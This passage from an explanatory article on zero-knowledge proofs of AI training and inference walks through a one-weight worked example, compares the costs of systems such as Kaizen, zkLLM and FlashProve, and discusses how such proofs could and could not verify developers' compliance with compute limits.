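*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that chains proofs in this way. Its final proof is the same size regardless of the number of training steps.

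Step 4 relies largely on two techniques, according to a survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The first, the sumcheck protocol, helps check the multiplication of large tables of numbers in a neural network, where each number in the result is a long sum. It reduces a claim about a sum of 2^30 terms (about a billion) to 30 short exchanges. In each, the verifier sends a random number and the prover replies with a simple formula. A false total is almost certain to fail. The second technique handles functions that are awkward to write as equations. The two sides agree on a table of valid inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

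### One weight and one gradient step

Take a model that multiplies its input *x* by a single weight *w*. The weight starts at 3, and the only training example is *x* = 2 with the correct answer *y* = 10. The model predicts 6, which is too low by 4. With a learning rate of 1/4, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error gives

w′ = w − ¼ (wx − y) x = 3 − ¼ × (6 − 10) × 2 = 5.

The new weight predicts 10, as it should. As constraints, the step becomes

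p = w × x,  e = p − y,  g = e × x,  4 × (w − w′) = g.

| The verifier sees | The developer keeps secret |
|---|---|
| The four equations and the learning rate | The example: x = 2, y = 10 |
| Commitments to the example, the old weight and the new weight | The weights: w = 3, w′ = 5 |
| The proof | The intermediate values: p = 6, e = −4, g = −8 |

Suppose the developer commits to a new weight of 6 instead. The last equation then has −12 on the left and −8 on the right, an error of −4. The verifier can test all four equations at once by choosing a random number *r* after the developer has committed to its values. If E₁ to E₄ are the errors in the equations, the developer must show that

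E₁ + E₂r + E₃r² + E₄r³ = 0.

If any error is nonzero, at most three values of *r* satisfy this. Many systems draw *r* from about 2^256 possible values, so cheating has practically no chance of succeeding. The developer hides the individual values by masking its replies with more random numbers.

Checking a rule about compute requires one more secret value, a counter of arithmetic operations. This step takes five operations, so the counter goes from 0 to 5, and the proof could show that the total is below 10 without revealing it. In the same way, the developer in the running example could prove that its largest model took less than 10^26 FLOP without disclosing that it took 6×10^25. The model's architecture is harder to hide because the equations normally describe it.

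### What the leading systems cost

Kaizen (2024) took 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10 million weights. zkLLM (2024) handled a language model with 13 billion weights, but proved only a forward pass. Most later training systems use LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the model. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves the forward pass, backward pass and update of each LoRA step, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines proofs of thousands of such steps into one certificate.

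Proofs of inference have advanced faster than proofs of training. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype for proving inference in mixture-of-experts models (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a system that proves whole replies, including the random choice of tokens. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead proves how well a committed model scores on data chosen by an auditor.

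| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Proving time | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Full training | 10 million | 15 minutes per step | 1.6 MB | 0.13 s |
| *VeriLoRA* | LoRA fine-tuning | 3–13 billion | 2–4 minutes per step | – | – |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA fine-tuning | – | 17–31 s per step | 4.1 MB for the run | 0.18 s |
| zkLLM | A forward pass on 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 13 minutes | Under 0.2 MB | – |
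| FlashProve | Inference | 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 19 MB | 17 s |
| Sable | Inference | 32 billion | 93 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 s | 18–21 MB for models a tenth the size | Under 0.5 s |

These systems ran on different hardware and offer different guarantees, so the times are only roughly comparable. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. The zkLLMPoT time is the sum of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial data, so a complete proof may take longer.

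The slowdown relative to ordinary computing is easier to compare. Xia and colleagues estimate it at about 1,000-fold for a *VeriLoRA* step. For zkLLM, a forward pass takes about two FLOP per weight per token, or 5.3×10^13 FLOP in total. If its A100 chip performs 1.5×10^14 useful FLOP per second, the pass takes 0.36 seconds, and proving takes about 2,300 times as long. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own serving software takes to compute the same tokens, and FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times the chip time of a standard system. The overhead of proving inference has therefore fallen by a factor of 25 or more in two years, partly because the newer systems ran on faster chips.

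Most of the remaining overhead comes from the arithmetic and the volume of data. AI chips are fastest with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use whole numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step for a model of 7 billion weights takes 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, and fits on one chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

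### A proof for 10^26 FLOP

The developer's 10,000 chips need about 290 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. If they then proved the whole run, and the slowdown stayed the same for a large model trained on many chips, it would take this long:

| Slowdown | Where the figure comes from | Time on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Sable, for inference | 40 years | 500,000 |
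| 1,000 | *VeriLoRA*, for fine-tuning | 790 years | 10 million |
| 500,000 | Estimate for full training by Baker and colleagues | 400,000 years | 5 billion |

The middle row is the best available measurement for training a language model. At $30,000 each, 10 million chips would cost $300 billion. The measurement leaves out the time needed to commit to the weights, which the developer must repeat at every step because full training changes every weight. On an A100, Liang and colleagues needed 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. At that rate, a model of 671 billion weights would take about a day on one chip, or 9 seconds if 10,000 chips shared the work perfectly. That would roughly double the length of a 10-second training step, a small increase compared with a thousandfold slowdown.

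Fine-tuning is more practical to prove. At 17 to 31 seconds per step, proving a 10,000-step run would take two to four days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports that combining the 10,000 proofs took another nine minutes on four chips. A regulator could realistically ask for such a proof when a developer claims it changed an approved model only in a permitted way.

### Proving a reply or a test score

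An inference proof shows that committed weights produced a certain reply, and an evaluation proof shows that they achieved a certain score. These proofs are useful for checking compliance with rules that require safety tests or that allow a developer to serve only approved models. They cannot verify a limit on training compute because they do not show how the developer obtained the weights.

Developers can already prove a model's test results with modest computing resources. FlashProve would take 2.6 hours on one H100 to prove the results of a test with 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 1,024 tokens each. The proofs would fill about 19 gigabytes, and a 24-thread processor would need almost five hours to verify them. Liang and colleagues have the developer commit to the model's weights before the auditor reveals any questions, so that the developer can't tailor the model to the test. The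 developer still has to see the questions to run the model on them, so the auditor can use each question only once. Running the test inside a protected environment can keep the questions secret.

Proving every reply to customers would require far too many chips. At FlashProve's slowdown, the developer in the example would need 430,000 to 560,000 chips on top of the 6,000 it uses for serving. If it committed to all its replies and then proved a random one in a thousand, it would need 430 to 560 extra chips.

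A larger obstacle is that both systems prove a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, while commercial services use rounded decimals. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, in a test of 192 replies from an ordinary serving system, none matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. An honest developer would therefore have to accept a looser check or serve the whole-number version, which may reduce quality. Sable's version picks the same most likely token as the original 86 per cent of the time and is slightly worse at predicting text.

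Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, does not hide the architecture, and might leak information about the weights through its proving time. Sable handles 16,384 tokens, but Solberg warns that about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its products.

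Even so, proofs of test scores and sampled replies are much closer to practical use than proofs of large training runs. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that verifiable inference also helps protect a model against tampering by insiders, so developers have their own reason to want it.

### Undeclared runs and unknown data

Even a perfect proof of one training run doesn't cover any other run. In a year, the developer's fleet can perform 1.26×10^26 FLOP at the ordinary rate. Suppose the developer proves the run behind its largest model, which took 6×10^25. The remaining 6.6×10^25 is too little for a separate forbidden run, but enough to continue training the same model to 1.26×10^26, which is over the limit. The developer would have to account for at least 2.6×10^25 of the remainder before the verifier could rule out such a continuation. The verifier also needs to know that there are 10,000 chips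 and how fast they can run, which no proof about a model can establish.

Zero knowledge also makes double counting possible. The developer could prove the same run twice with fresh commitments, and the two proofs would look like separate work and count twice toward the fleet's capacity. Starting each run from its own jointly chosen random number, as with re-runs, would prevent this.

A proof also does not show where the work took place. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for checking commercial AI services, describes an inference proof as evidence that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, whichever chip performed it. A developer could therefore use a proof of a run in an unregistered data centre to account for the time its registered chips spent on a secret run. The developer would need a second large fleet of chips, which a chip registry makes harder to assemble.

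A commitment to data has a similar limit because it fixes the data without describing it. A developer could label private messages as licensed books, or commit to text written by a forbidden model, and the training proof would still pass. An auditor who read a sample might notice, but the proof is meant to make reading the data unnecessary. The developer could also prove that every document came from a list signed by its publisher, or that an agreed filter had checked it. The result would then depend on the publishers' honesty or the filter's quality.

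### Mathematics instead of a chipmaker

Confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs can support similar statements about a model, but they depend on different things:

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier relies on | Cryptography, correct equations and a correct checking program | The chipmaker's keys, firmware and design, and the physical security of the server |
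| What the owner gains by opening the server | Nothing that helps to forge a proof | Possibly the signing key, and with it the power to forge reports |
| Slowdown | About 40-fold to 1,000-fold | Usually under 25 per cent |
| Does it identify the chip? | No | Yes |

Proofs therefore suit rival states much better. Neither state has to trust an American chip company, and each can write its own program to check the same proof. The developer could even produce the proof on chips that the verifier considers compromised.

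The mathematics must also describe the right computation. In a toy system where numbers wrap around at 101, a total of 120 looks the same as 19, so a compute counter could pass its limit and appear small again. Solberg adds bounds to every equation to prevent this. One missing bound could let a cheat through even if the cryptography is sound. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's security properties with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree.

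Proofs based on elliptic curves, including zkLLM's, could be forged if someone builds a large quantum computer. FlashProve and Sable use hash functions that are expected to resist quantum attacks better.

A zero-knowledge proof hides the developer's weights and data only from the people who check it. The machine that produces the proof has full access to both, so a developer that rents its chips may also want confidential computing.

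### Proving a sample of the steps

The developer could make proofs practical for a large run by proving only a few randomly chosen steps, just as a re-run checks only some segments. At 10 seconds per step, the 174-day run behind the largest model has about 1.5 million steps. With a thousandfold slowdown, proving 300 of them would occupy the whole fleet for 35 days. Proving 18, which is enough to catch a large misreport of compute, would take about two days.

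Sampling loses the main advantage of a complete chain. If the developer secretly swapped in better weights at a single step, 300 random checks would have only a 0.02 per cent chance of including that step. The verifier would have to look for the chip time used to train the better weights, which the developer would have to hide with false records of other work. It would also help to always prove certain steps, such as the random initialisation and every point where one run takes weights from another.

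The most detailed plan for a large run comes from Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The developer commits to its data, architecture and starting weights, then records hashes of intermediate results as it trains. Devices on the network cables separately hash the traffic between servers. If the verifier challenges a step, the developer repeats it on its own chips and proves that the values match the earlier hashes and that randomly chosen operations within the step are correct. The proof checks the floating-point numbers the chips actually used, and it keeps the architecture secret.

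All the hashes except those from the network devices come from the developer. Without the devices, the developer could invent consistent records of a run that never happened, a problem that mathematics can't solve.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, mostly to make the chips give identical results each time. The estimate excludes the cost of producing the proofs. They expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models like DeepSeek's that send each token to only part of the network, so it would miss some of the runs that a regulator cares about most.

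For inference, Song also proposes proofs of random samples that allow for rounding, so that a provider can keep its normal serving software. With the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Lowering the tolerance to 10 per cent makes each proof require about 6.6 times as much computation.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use a zero-knowledge proof. The verifier picks one output value, checks it against the values that fed into it, then picks one of those at random and repeats the check until it reaches the input. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes and reliably caught substituted models in experiments. But each check reveals some of the model's weights and intermediate values, so the method suits published models better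 than secret ones.
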